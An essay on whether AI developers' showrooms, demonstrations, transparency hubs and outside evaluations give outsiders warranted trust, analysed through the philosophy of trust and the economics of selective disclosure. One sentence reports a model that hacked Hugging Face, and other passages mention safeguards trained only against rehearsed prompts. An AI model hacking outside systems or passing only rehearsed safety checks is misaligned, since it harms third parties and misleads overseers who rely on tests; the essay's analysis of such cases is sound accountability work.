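# Can staged transparency exhibits build warranted trust in AI developers?

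## What staged transparency is, and when trust is warranted

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI), such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, do most of their work out of public view. Legislators, regulators, customers and journalists have to decide how much to rely on these companies, but they seldom see how models are trained, which tests the models fail or how well they are guarded against theft. In response, developers show parts of their work through office tours, model demonstrations, published test results and access for chosen researchers. A staged exhibit is a display in which the company chooses what to show, to whom and under what conditions. The display may be accurate in every detail, because "staged" refers only to who controls it.

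Suppose a legislator's aide visits a company's demonstration room. At the host's suggestion, the aide asks the model for help making a nerve agent, and the model refuses. The aide now knows that this version of the model, with these settings, refused that wording of the request, but knows much less about the company. The aide would see the same refusal whether the developer had spent two years on safeguards or had trained the model last week to refuse the handful of requests that visitors usually think of. The refusal doesn't show whether a cleverer phrasing would get through, or whether the company would delay a profitable release after a bad test result.

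### The forms an exhibit takes

Staged exhibits take three main forms. The first is a visitor centre or guided tour, where people see the company's premises and whatever the hosts have put there. The second is a sandboxed demonstration, where people watch or use a working model in a closed set-up. Staff have fixed the model's version, the tools it can reach and often the tasks. The third is model access for selected researchers, who may test a model for days or weeks with their own methods, usually through a channel the company controls (structured access).

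The social media company TikTok has built centres where outsiders can see how it moderates content, but no AI developer appears to run a standing public centre that shows how it trains, tests and secures its models. Google (2023) announced that a public visitor centre would open at its headquarters in Mountain View, California, on 12 October of that year, and Outgoing's *Google Visitor Experience*, an events listing, still advertised a market there for June 2026. According to The Almanac, a local newspaper, staff direct visitors to the store, the café or the corporate art collection, none of which shows how Google develops its AI.

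OpenAI's "Workshop" in Washington is closer to the aide's demonstration room. Albergotti's *OpenAI to open first DC office to push policy goals* (2025), published while the space was being planned, described a combined policy hub and showroom where some visitors would get early previews of products. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told Albergotti that the technology was "our best advocate, our best educator, our best lobbyist". The Workshop opened on 13 May 2026. Hoodline's *OpenAI Turns Penn Quarter Office Into AI Showroom For Power Brokers* (2026), which draws on the Washington Business Journal, describes about 14,500 square feet with few desks, many meeting rooms and stations where policymakers can try the tools. In its newsletter, *Intelligence as a Utility*, OpenAI promises trainings and talks for elected officials, regulators, civil servants, teachers and others;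 the first outside visitors were local teenagers preparing to apply to college. All of this teaches people to use the products, perhaps well, but learning to use ChatGPT does not show a regulator how OpenAI decides that a model is safe to release. OpenAI also has an interest in winning visitors' goodwill. Axios (2026), which interviewed Lehane at the new office, reported that he was worried about the rising risk that AI becomes unpopular.

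Press visits are another near equivalent. In *I went inside OpenAI’s secretive San Francisco headquarters*, Smith (2026) describes being invited to an educational seminar there. Staff let him wander fairly freely beforehand but not take photographs. He found a player piano, a papier-mâché frog, and wall signs with historical pictures and paragraphs of text that reminded him of a museum. The seminar was off the record, so his readers learned about the furnishings but not about the seminar itself.

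Demonstrations for officials can be more substantial and less flattering. Constantin (2026), in *What OpenAI will show the White House this week*, reported that OpenAI CEO Sam Altman was to brief the Trump administration on a model that had solved an 80-year-old mathematical problem and had also hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Governments may also get to test models themselves. A June 2026 executive order calls for developers to hand over models for up to 30 days of government testing before full release, though developers may decline, according to UPI's *OpenAI CEO Altman to meet with politicians, officials in D.C*. Anthropic has gone further by agreeing to let outside evaluators work inside the company; its *Partnerships* page lists a September 2026 agreement on this with the consulting firm Accenture.

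*Building trust in AI*, an undated article on the OECD's AI policy site, describes one online safety hub, Anthropic's Transparency Hub, which collects information on how the company develops models, the results of its capability and safety evaluations, and figures on how it enforces its rules against misuse. Anyone can read the hub, but Anthropic decides what it includes.

### Why developers hold things back

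Even a perfectly honest developer would need to keep some information secret. A complete record of tests for dangerous abilities would include the model's best answers to dangerous questions and the prompts that got past its safeguards, which others could misuse. Publishing the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, would let anyone run it without the company's filters and retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests. If the company published a training method that took years and a great deal of money to find, rivals could copy it for nothing. A detailed account of how the company protects its weights would help someone steal them. Logs of real conversations are probably the best evidence of how people use and abuse a model, but they are full of private details about users' health, quarrels and business plans.

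A company with something to hide can give the same reasons. If a developer says that a test result is too dangerous to publish, an outsider can't check that claim without seeing the result. This allows selective disclosure, in which a developer tells the truth about some facts and leaves out others.

In a mild example from September 2026, OpenAI said on a Monday that it was holding back a new model because its researchers had voiced security concerns. The next day Altman opened the company's developer conference by announcing several new products, including an always-on agent called Dots. *OpenAI CEO announces new AI agent and avoids mention of security concerns* (Huamani, 2026) reported that he did not mention the withheld model. OpenAI had already disclosed the decision, so nobody who followed the news was deceived. But someone who judged the company by the keynote alone would have missed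 both the researchers' concerns, which were worrying, and the company's decision to hold back a release because of them, which was in its favour and arguably the most informative thing it did that week.

### Reliance, trust and trustworthiness

Philosophers usually separate trust from reliance. Someone who relies on a chair may be disappointed when it breaks, but it would be strange to feel betrayed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* sets out several accounts of the difference. For Annette Baier, trusting people means relying on their goodwill. For Katherine Hawley, the difference is commitment. Someone who regularly eats a colleague's leftover lunch relies on the colleague, but it becomes a matter of trust once the colleague has promised to bring lunch for two. Karen Jones holds that only things with wills can be trusted, and she thinks firms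 and government bodies have wills.

Hawley's account suits AI developers best, because they make commitments in public and outsiders have few ways to judge their goodwill. On this account, someone trusts a developer if they believe it will keep a commitment and they would lose something if it did not. A developer is trustworthy if it is in fact able and disposed to keep the commitment. Most philosophers in this literature also treat trust as a three-place relation, in which A trusts B to do X. "Do you trust Anthropic?" is therefore a poor question, because a person might sensibly trust a company to protect customers' data but doubt that it would report an accident promptly.

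Asking for evidence can conflict with asking for trust. Baier called trust a "fragile plant" that may not survive an inspection of its roots, and a parent who secretly follows a teenager's car has stopped trusting the teenager to drive straight home. On this view, a developer that outsiders could check completely would not need their trust. The philosopher Onora O'Neill agrees in a lecture text hosted by the University of Cambridge, which says that trust is unnecessary where there are guarantees or proofs, and that people need it because all guarantees are incomplete. In practice, nobody outside a developer will see everything, but what they do see can be better or worse evidence about the rest.

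### O'Neill on well-placed trust

O'Neill argues in her talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?* that the proper aim is "intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust". Companies and governments often speak of building or restoring trust as though more were always better, which she thinks is a mistake. People can trust too much, like the investors who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff, or too little, like the parents who refused the measles vaccine.

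Her 2009 lecture on auditing, *What makes a Good Auditor?*, develops the argument. Trust benefits the people who place it only if they place it well, although misplaced trust can benefit those who live by deceiving others. Opinion polls measure attitudes, so they can't show whether trust is well placed. A 2007 British poll found that 90 per cent of respondents generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18 per cent trusted journalists, but not whether any given doctor deserved that trust. Trustworthiness is much harder to observe because untrustworthy people fail unless they hide what they are, which matters a great deal in a demonstration room. People therefore need evidence about particular claims and commitments, including the honesty, reliability, competence and motivation of whoever makes them.

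People without expertise must also be able to use the evidence. O'Neill's examples of failure include medical consent forms that patients sign without understanding, and school league tables that anyone can read but that treat good marks in all subjects as equivalent. Anthropic faces the same trade-off between detail and readability in its hub. *Building trust in AI* notes that model cards, the technical documents that developers publish with a model, often fail to reach non-specialists, and presents the hub's simplified "model report" as the remedy. Simplifying the report makes it readable but also gives the company another decision about what to leave out.

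In *A Point of View*, an essay for the BBC, O'Neill argues that publishing information guarantees nothing, since many people will not find it, understand it, or know whether to believe it. She prefers the example of a shop that takes back unwanted goods with no questions asked. The policy is persuasive because a shop selling rubbish could not afford it. A careless developer, however, can show a refusal in a demonstration room with almost no effort or expense.

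Some developers would accept part of this. In remarks that Willison (2026) quoted on his blog in August, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called AI's unpopularity "fundamentally a crisis of trust" and doubted that a glitzy marketing campaign would cure it. What would work, he said, "is actually curing cancer". That is a better answer than advertising, but a cure would be evidence of competence and little evidence of whether the company reports its failures honestly. O'Neill's list includes both competence and honesty.

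### Warranted trust

O'Neill's standard needs a test for when trust is well placed. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) offers one for trust in AI systems. It uses "contract" to mean any explicit or implicit expectation about what a system will do, such as giving correct diagnoses or not discriminating by race. A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep that contract. A person's trust is warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it, so that changing the system's ability to keep the contract would change the person's trust.

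Their example is a program with an attractive interface. Well-funded projects tend to have both good interfaces and good models, so a user who trusts the program for its looks will often be right. The trust is still unwarranted, because the user would go on trusting the program if someone made the model's predictions worse and left the interface alone. Under this definition, trust can be unwarranted even if it never leads to harm. This seems correct, because a user who trusts a program for its looks has no protection when a good interface hides a bad model.

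The definition also suggests an experiment in which researchers measure people's trust in a system, change how trustworthy the system is, for instance by handicapping it, and then measure trust again. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of it was warranted. In the demonstration room, researchers could show half the visitors a robustly trained model and the other half a model that refuses only the rehearsed requests. If both groups left equally impressed, the exhibit would have produced reassurance, meaning a rise in trust that would have occurred whether or not the developer was trustworthy. If visitors could spend an afternoon typing their own requests, the two groups' trust might well diverge, since some visitors in the second group would find a request that the model wrongly failed to refuse.

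Most outsiders cannot follow a model's inner reasoning, so they have to base their trust on how it behaves in tests. Jacovi and colleagues point out that this is trust in the test. That trust is warranted only if a system that could not keep the contract would fail the test. When ordinary people rely on an expert's verdict instead, the question becomes whether the expert is trustworthy, and who chose and paid that person.

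### From a system to a company

Jacovi and colleagues deliberately leave trust in the developer out of their account. They class it as trust between people, and they think it is ill-defined whether such trust is warranted, because capable, well-meaning people can still fail through bad luck. For example, it is hard to call someone who promises to help and then falls ill either trustworthy or untrustworthy. Jacovi and colleagues note that sociologists avoid this problem by judging from the result, counting trust as justified if the other party did not betray it.

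Judging AI developers by results has drawbacks, since a reckless company may be lucky for years and the result that exposes it may be the accident everyone wanted to avoid. It seems better to apply the causal test to companies, with O'Neill's four qualities in place of a system's capability. Trust in a developer is then warranted to the extent that it responds to the developer's actual honesty, competence, reliability and motivation in the matter at hand. A careful company can still suffer a break-in through bad luck, but that would no longer prove that trusting the company had been a mistake.

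The test is harder to apply to a company than to a program. Unlike the program with the handsome interface, a company designs its exhibits to win people over, knows who is coming and stands to gain financially from a good impression. Nor can anyone run the experiment, because there is no careless copy of OpenAI to show a second group of visitors, so one has to reason about what a careless company would have shown in the same position. The most important commitments also concern future conduct under commercial pressure, and a company can abandon them after a change of management.

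For that reasoning, it helps to ask who chooses what outsiders see, who may probe it, and who may report the findings. At each of these points, a developer could keep outsiders' beliefs about it from reflecting what it is really like.

An exhibition at the Exploratorium, a science museum in San Francisco, shows why the first question is not enough. Axios' *Museum exhibit on AI prompts hard questions* (2025) reports that Anthropic was the presenting sponsor of "Adventures in AI" but, according to officials, had no say in its curation. Visitors could try Claude and ChatGPT, see how much water a query used, and open filing cabinets of empty folders labelled with data missing from AI models. A company's own showroom might well have left out the water use and the empty folders. But the museum could exhibit only what was available to it, and independent curation gave it no view of Anthropic's internal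 tests or decisions. To examine those, outsiders need a right to probe, which means asking their own questions, going off the script and following up odd answers.

Researchers' right to report their findings matters because most people will never examine the model themselves. If ten researchers examine a model, three find serious faults and the company stops those three from publishing, the public hears only from the seven who were satisfied, all of whom may be competent and sincere.

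## Theory: what a display chosen by the company can prove

The aide in the demonstration room watched a model refuse a dangerous request. How far that should change the aide's opinion of the company depends on how often careful and careless companies would manage the same display. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, makes this exact. In its odds form it is a single multiplication:

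odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable an observation is if a claim is true than if it is false. Here the claim is that the developer is careful, meaning it keeps its safety commitments.

Suppose the aide is initially 50 per cent confident that the developer is careful, which is odds of 1 to 1. A careful developer gets through the demonstration without a mishap 95 per cent of the time, and a careless one does so 90 per cent of the time because it has rehearsed too. A smooth demonstration therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06, which raises the odds to 1.06 to 1 and the aide's confidence to about 51 per cent. A botched demonstration would be more informative, since its ratio of 0.05 ÷ 0.10 would cut the aide's confidence to 33 per cent, but rehearsal makes mishaps rare.

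Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, calls an observation "neutral" if it is equally probable whatever the truth is. A neutral observation does not change a rational observer's beliefs. The rehearsed demonstration is very nearly neutral. If visitors still leave much more confident than they arrived, most of the increase is reassurance, because a careless company's demonstration would have produced it too.

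### Who picks the sample

Suppose now that the developer keeps a record of every safety alert its staff have received. A careful developer's records are all clean, while 5 per cent of a careless developer's show an alert that someone ignored. The aide picks 20 records at random and all are clean. This result is certain if the developer is careful and has a probability of 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 0.36, if it is careless. The likelihood ratio is 1 ÷ 0.36, or about 2.8, which raises the aide's confidence that the developer is careful from 50 to about 74 per cent. If the aide reads 60 records and all are clean, the probability of that result at a careless developer is about 0.046, the ratio is about 22 and the aide's confidence rises to about 96 per cent.

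These figures make the exercise look slightly more informative than it is, because even careful developers have some bad records. If 1 per cent of a careful developer's records were bad, 20 clean ones would raise the aide's confidence to about 70 per cent instead of 74.

The result changes if the company picks the records. A careless developer with 10,000 of them has about 9,500 clean ones, and its staff could find 20 in a morning. Both kinds of company can therefore produce 20 clean records with certainty, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the aide's confidence stays at 50 per cent. Handing over 2,000 clean records would look far more impressive but wouldn't change that figure. Even though every record is genuine, the aide has learned only that the company has some clean records, which the aide already knew.

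Choosing among repeated attempts has a similar effect. If an AI agent fails at a task 60 per cent of the time and its developer films five attempts and shows the best, the chance of having at least one success to show is 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92 per cent. An agent that fails only 5 per cent of the time will almost always have one, so the likelihood ratio between the good agent and the poor one is about 1.08. A viewer who initially gave a 50 per cent chance that the agent was the good one should move to 52 per cent. A single successful attempt, filmed live, would have a ratio of 0.95 ÷ 0.40 and move the same viewer to about 70 per cent. Five successes in five unedited attempts would move them to almost 99 per cent. Viewers can't tell from a video of one success whether it was the only attempt or the best of five. Benchmark scores have the same problem when a developer tests many versions and submits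 the highest score.

Selection doesn't always make evidence less informative, though. *Strategic sample selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) compares the best results from a larger set with the same number of random results, and finds that the chosen ones can be more or less informative, depending on how the data are distributed. The University of Copenhagen's short account of the research, *Strategic Sample Selection Benefitting a Decision Maker*, gives the example of an examiner who can ask questions at random or let the candidate choose from a larger batch.

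Letting the company choose what to show could help an examiner. Suppose a test score equals true ability plus bell-shaped noise. The best of ten scores is too high by about one and a half standard deviations of the noise on average, but it varies about two-fifths less than a single score. An examiner who knows there were ten attempts can subtract the expected excess and get a better estimate than one random score would give. The correction requires knowing the number of attempts and a scale on which the best results can still differ. It fails for records that can be no better than clean, because a careless company's best 20 are all clean and look exactly like a careful company's.

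### Unravelling

An audience can also reason that if the company had something better to show, it would presumably have shown it. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom worked out what happens when people carry this reasoning to its conclusion.

In Grossman's example, a seller offers boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box can hold from 0 to 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller is not allowed to lie but can be vague. If the label says "at least six apples", buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. If there is no label, they should expect the box to be empty.

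*Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford University lecture notes by Kevin Smith, illustrates the argument with students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only those above 3.8 reveal their grades, an employer will assume that a silent student has the average grade of the rest, 2.9. Every student between 2.9 and 3.8 now loses by keeping quiet, so they reveal their grades too. That lowers the average of those still silent to 2.45, so everyone above 2.45 reveals theirs, and so on. Economists call this unravelling. At the end, only a student with the lowest possible grade has no reason to reveal it, and the employer correctly takes silence to mean the lowest grade.

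Milgrom's proof reaches the same conclusion without the step-by-step argument. A seller can always reveal everything, so one who reveals less must expect the buyer to rate the product at least as highly as the full facts would justify. But a rational buyer's estimates are correct on average, so if none are below the truth, none can be above it either, and the seller gains nothing by being vague.

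If this described AI developers, staged exhibits would be harmless. If a company showed its model refusing requests but left out its tests of whether the model helps with biological weapons, everyone would conclude that those tests had gone as badly as possible. To avoid that, the company would publish them. A law requiring disclosure would then add little to a law against lying.

However, the argument depends on several conditions holding at once. The sender's statements must be truthful, or at least easy to check, and making them must cost nothing. The audience must know that the sender has the information, and must assume the worst if the sender doesn't disclose it. Milgrom acknowledges that these assumptions are strong, since they in effect let the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". An AI developer can easily make that statement, but at present hardly anyone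 outside the company could check it.

### Why companies can stay silent

In a 1983 model by the accounting theorist Robert Verrecchia, described in the notes by Smith, disclosure costs the company a fixed amount. If companies' safety is spread evenly on a scale from 0 to 100 and publishing the evidence costs the equivalent of 10 points, companies below 20 stay silent. The audience, knowing this, rates a silent company at 10, the average of that group. A company at exactly 20 gets 10 either way, because disclosing would earn it a rating of 20 minus the cost of 10. If the cost reaches 50, no company discloses, and the audience can't tell a very safe developer from a very unsafe one.

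Disclosure has real drawbacks for AI developers, such as the danger of publishing attack prompts or security details. These drawbacks differ between companies, which makes silence harder to interpret. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that has found verifiable evidence of a dangerous ability in its own model. A public warning lets outsiders prepare defences, but it also suggests to a rival that the laboratory is ahead, and the rival may speed up its research. Advanced laboratories have the most to lose from being chased, so whenever warnings provoke a chase, they warn less often than others. In one numerical example, they make up 60 per cent of laboratories with a dangerous finding but only half of those that issue a warning. On Ding's assumptions, then, a silent laboratory might be hiding a danger because it is careless or because it has a lead to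 protect, so an audience that always assumed the worst would sometimes be unfair.

Unravelling can also fail when disclosure costs nothing. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold forecasts whose release would move the share price but wouldn't change the firm's future earnings. One of his answers is that investors may not know whether the manager has a forecast. A manager with bad news can then keep quiet and pass for one with no news.

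Surprisingly little doubt is enough. On the same scale from 0 to 100, let there be some chance that a company has no result to disclose, perhaps because it never ran the test. Working through Dye's model gives the following:

| Chance that the company has no result | Companies that hide their result | How the audience rates a silent company |
|---|---|---|
| 0 per cent | none | 0 |
| 1 per cent | those below about 9 | about 9 |
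| 10 per cent | those below about 24 | about 24 |
| 50 per cent | those below about 41 | about 41 |

If there is a 10 per cent chance that a developer doesn't know its score, one that knows it would score 3 can say nothing and a rational audience will treat it as a 24. The audience's estimate is right on average, but it is too low for companies that really have no result and too high for the worst companies.

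Smith thinks this model suits drug companies, whose trials produce verifiable results at times that outsiders can't predict. Tests for dangerous abilities in AI models seem similar, because a regulator may not know which tests a developer has run, whether they finished, or whether they produced anything clear. Results also arrive at different times. Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2011) point out that a manager deciding whether to disclose one item has to consider what else may turn up, so a developer with a mediocre result in May might wait until July in case a better one arrives.

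Dye's later paper, *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, found that the more likely investors are to learn whether a firm has information, the worse the news has to be before the firm withholds it. This suggests a fairly inexpensive remedy. If developers had to register each safety test when it began, outsiders would know that a result existed and could ask what had happened to it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a paper on reviews by outsiders working inside AI companies, considers announcing that a review took place without publishing its findings. It objects that outsiders would have no basis for judging whether the developer had dealt with any problems. Outsiders would indeed be unable to judge that, but in Dye's model even the announcement alone does some good, because the company can no longer appear not to have looked for problems.

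Registration would not solve the problem of the 10,000 records, where outsiders know that the company has data but not how much. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (Gao, 2022) starts from the observation that it is easier to verify that data are real than that they are complete. In Gao's model, a company with a lot of data and a poor record drops enough unfavourable observations that the rest looks like the complete data of a better company. The careless developer above could delete its 500 bad records and present itself as a careful developer with 9,500. This fails if the audience knows that there should be 10,000. Gao shows that outcomes approach full disclosure as uncertainty about the amount of data disappears. Until then, honest companies with small datasets lose out, because rational audiences suspect them of trimming even though they reveal everything.

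A visitor's simplest defence is to learn how many items the sample was drawn from before looking at it, but this won't help much if time is short. Milgrom also studied a buyer who can absorb only a few of many facts, and found an equilibrium in which the seller always presents the most favourable ones. The buyer's best response is to assume that everything left out is no better than the worst item shown. An official on a two-hour tour is in the same position, and can correct for the selection but can't recover the facts it left out.

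### Designing the test

In the cases so far, the company has gained by leaving things out. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that a sender who must report every result can still sway a perfectly rational audience if he chooses which test to run.

Their example is a prosecutor facing a judge. Of every 100 defendants, 30 are guilty, and the judge knows this. She considers convicting an innocent defendant as bad as acquitting a guilty one, so she will convict if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants a conviction every time. He decides whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask the experts, but he must by law report the full outcome. The judge knows exactly how he designed the investigation.

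The judge would acquit everyone without an investigation and convict only the 30 guilty defendants after a perfect one. The prosecutor gets the most convictions from an investigation that points to guilt for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. When the result points to guilt, the defendant is equally likely to be guilty or innocent, and the judge convicts. (Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she settles ties in the prosecutor's favour; he could avoid ties by incriminating very slightly fewer innocent people.) She convicts 60 of the 100 defendants, although she knows that 70 are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

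The odds of guilt start at 3 to 7, and the incriminating result has a likelihood ratio of 7 to 3, so by Bayes' rule it brings them to exactly even. The 40 defendants without that result are certainly innocent. The judge's average belief is still 30 per cent, because she puts the probability of guilt at one half in 60 per cent of cases and at zero in the other 40 per cent. No test can shift a rational person's average belief, but the prosecutor can choose one that brings the judge's belief up to her threshold for conviction as often as possible. The investigation doesn't make her verdicts any more accurate. Without it she would acquit everyone and be right in 70 cases out of 100, and with it she is right about the 30 guilty defendants and the 40 she acquits, which is also 70.

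An AI developer could be in the prosecutor's position. Suppose 30 per cent of new models have safeguards that would hold, and a regulator approves any model whose safeguards have at least a 50 per cent chance of holding. The company proposes a test that every sound model passes, along with three-sevenths of the unsound ones. The test might be a set of well-known attack prompts that any developer can train against. Even if the company publishes the test in advance and reports the result honestly, the regulator approves 60 per cent of models, half of which have safeguards that would fail.

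Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender can gain in this way if the audience would not otherwise do what he wants and a small change in its beliefs would not change its decision. Approvals, purchases and votes tend to meet these conditions because they are yes-or-no decisions. The company would not gain in this way from an investor if the price he would pay rose in proportion to his confidence.

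A regulator could respond by demanding 90 per cent confidence. If it could be relied on to stick to that, the company's best test would pass only about one unsound model in 21, and the regulator would approve about 33 models in 100. Better still, the regulator could choose the test itself. Real developers also have more freedom than the prosecutor, because they can often run several tests and publish the one that went well, and outsiders may know little about how a test was built. The audience may therefore gain nothing even when a company truthfully reports the result of a test that outsiders understand, which is close to the best behaviour one could hope for from a company that designs its own test.

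### Displays that cost a careless company more

An exhibit can avoid these problems if a careless company would be unwilling to copy it. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) started the economic study of such signals. In the standard version of its model, as Kurlat and Scheuer describe it, education adds nothing to a worker's productivity but is harder for less productive workers to obtain. Employers can therefore treat a qualification as evidence of ability if the reward for it is large enough to attract able workers but too small to attract the rest.

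An expensive display does not by itself show that a company is careful. Suppose being trusted is worth $10 million to any developer, perhaps because it wins a government contract, and a visitor centre costs $5 million whether the company is careful or careless. Both kinds of company will build one, so a visitor learns only that the company had $5 million to spend. A display can separate careful companies from careless ones only if it costs the careless ones more.

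O'Neill's shop with its no-questions refunds gives a signal of this kind. Grossman made a similar argument about warranties. A buyer may be unable to judge a car's quality, but anyone can see whether it breaks down, and a guarantee against breakdowns costs more to the maker of a bad car. Spence's employers need to know how education and ability go together among workers, whereas Grossman's buyers face one seller and ask why it is offering less than a full guarantee. A guarantee works only if it is tied to something people can observe after the sale. An AI developer could credibly promise to compensate customers for an outage, but a promise to pay a penalty if it conceals an accident is worth much less, because successful concealment would never trigger the payment.

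Inviting hostile researchers to look for faults can be strong evidence that a developer is careful, even before they find anything. Suppose they would have an 8 per cent chance of finding a serious fault at a careful developer and a 60 per cent chance at a careless one, and that such a discovery would cost either company $25 million. The expected cost of inviting them is then $2 million for the careful developer and $15 million for the careless one. If being trusted is worth $10 million to either company, only the careful one will invite them.

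The terms of the visit can easily ruin this signal. If the company allows the critics one afternoon and a fixed list of questions, their chance of finding the careless developer's fault might drop to 20 per cent. The careless developer's expected cost is then $5 million, so it invites them too. Choosing which critics to invite can weaken the signal in the same way. Jorgensen, Li and Melumad (2022), in *Selective Disclosure, Expertise Acquisition and Price Informativeness*, note that research on disclosure has neglected the choice of audience. That is a serious gap for model access, where the developer often decides which researchers get in, and friendly or inexpert ones are less likely to expose a fault. A bigger prize also weakens the signal. If trust were worth $20 million, the careless company would risk even the full inspection, and AI developers are competing for far more than that.

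**Giving up a veto.** Suppose an outside evaluator finds serious faults at 80 per cent of careless developers and 10 per cent of careful ones. If the evaluator will publish whatever happens, a clean report has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 ÷ 0.2, or 4.5, and raises confidence that the developer is careful from 50 to about 82 per cent. Now suppose the developer quietly hires ten such evaluators, can block any report and publishes one clean one. If the evaluators find or miss faults independently, a careless developer has an 89 per cent chance of getting at least one clean report, and a careful one is almost certain to get one. The ratio falls to about 1.12 and confidence reaches only 53 per cent, though the published report may be word for word the same.

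Giving up the veto is also a signal. Under these assumptions, a careless developer that gives it up is eight times as likely as a careful one to face a damaging report. The signal only works if the developer gives up the veto before reading the report, since doing so afterwards carries no risk. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes a version in which the developer has a limited time to correct factual errors and request the removal of sensitive material, while the evaluators keep editorial control. This seems a sensible compromise as long as the evaluators can refuse a request, because a developer that can insist on removing any passage it calls sensitive has kept much of its veto.

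**Publishing bad results.** According to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), developers may be reluctant to publish the results of stress tests, in which people try to get round the safeguards, if those results suggest weak protection. Publication is valuable as evidence because of this reluctance. A developer with sound safeguards has a few embarrassing results to report, while one with poor safeguards might have to report that nearly every attack worked. Committing before testing to publish every result would therefore do much more harm to the developer with poor safeguards.

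A bad result is weaker evidence if the company picks it out afterwards. Gao discusses an earlier model in which some senders are honest by nature and report everything. Since honest senders always have some bad news, a strategic sender may benefit from including a little to look like one of them. A frank "limitations" page at the end of a glowing report may be honest or may be an attempt to look honest, and readers cannot tell which from the page alone.

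A company can benefit commercially from disclosing some kinds of bad news. Ding recalls Anthropic's disclosure in April 2026 that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The warning gave people a reason to protect their systems, but it also advertised a very capable model. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". He runs a competitor, so he isn't neutral, but the objection has some force. Saying that its model is dangerously powerful may harm a company much less than admitting that its staff ignored an alarm for three days. Outsiders would learn more from the second admission about whether the company can be trusted, because making it has no obvious commercial benefit.

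### What the theory leaves open

These models depend on numbers that nobody knows, such as what share of careless developers would pass a given demonstration and how often a hostile researcher would find an existing fault. They are therefore useful mainly for comparing arrangements. For example, 20 records that the visitor picks will be better evidence than 20 that the company picks, whatever the true rate of bad records.

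A larger gap is that the theory mostly assumes how real audiences react. Unravelling depends on people being suspicious of silence. Suppose a quarter of the audience treats any silent company as average, while the rest reason correctly. If companies care about their average rating, every company below 20 on the scale from 0 to 100 gains by saying nothing, even though disclosure is free and everyone knows that the results exist. If half the audience treats silent companies this way, the cut-off rises to 33. Experiments on how people interpret silence would be needed to tell whether the true share is closer to a tenth or nine-tenths.

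The audience in particular may not be as rational as the theory assumes. *Persuasion Bias in Science* reports an experimental game in which a researcher can manipulate how a sample is chosen to win an evaluator's approval. Participants playing the researcher behaved as the theory predicted, but those playing the evaluator departed from it significantly.

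## Experiments and surveys: how disclosure changes trust

Unravelling works only if the audience treats silence as bad news. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested whether people do this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*. In their game, a sender decides whether to show private information to a receiver, who then has to act. Senders showed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about the withheld information.

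The players also stated their beliefs. Senders' decisions to withhold information were strongly related to how they expected receivers to react, and those expectations were accurate on average. Withholding was therefore a sensible response to a credulous audience, and a company that knows its audience fairly well could make the same calculation.

Receivers made this mistake when they lacked repeated feedback. Receivers who learn after every round what a silent sender was hiding can discover that it is usually bad. An official who tours an AI company gets no such feedback. If the hosts left out a poor test result, the official may hear about it years later through a leak, or never. But officials know that their hosts have a commercial interest, and some question companies as part of their job, so they may start out warier than the receivers did.

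A column on these findings in the research outlet VoxEU concludes that policymakers should help customers "understand the sound of silence". For AI, a regulator could publish a list of standard safety tests with a blank beside each one a developer had not reported. Visitors who had never heard of a test would then know its result was missing.

### Visible effort and empty reasons

Displays can also win people over with features that have no bearing on quality. *The Labor Illusion* (Buell and Norton, 2011) reports five experiments with simulated travel and dating websites. Although customers usually dislike waiting, they sometimes preferred a website that displayed signs of effort during a wait to one that returned the same results instantly.

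A tour that shows visitors a room of staff trying to break the company's model has a similar appeal. Visible effort is some evidence of care if careful companies employ more such staff than careless ones do. But a careless company can fill one room for the day, and visitors can't tell from the corridor whether anyone acts on what the staff find. Buell and Norton measured how much people valued a service, not whether they believed the company was honest, so their result only suggests how such a tour might work.

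Being watched can also improve the work itself. *Creating Reciprocal Value Through Operational Transparency* reports two field and two laboratory experiments in food service in which customers and staff could see each other. This contributed to a 22.2 per cent rise in the quality that customers reported, and cut the time taken to serve them by 19.2 per cent. Customers who watched may simply have been more generous in their ratings, but the faster service was a real change in the work. In the laboratory, staff who could see customers felt that their work was more appreciated. These customers were watching staff prepare the food they had ordered. In a demonstration room well away from the people who train and test a model, visitors and those people cannot see each other, so there is little reason to expect the same improvement.

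Companies also give reasons for what they do, and a reason can reassure people without telling them anything. In an experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, a researcher asked people at a library copying machine if they could go first. When the request was small, 60 per cent agreed with no reason given, 94 per cent when the researcher claimed to be in a rush, and 93 per cent when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which is true of everyone at a copying machine.

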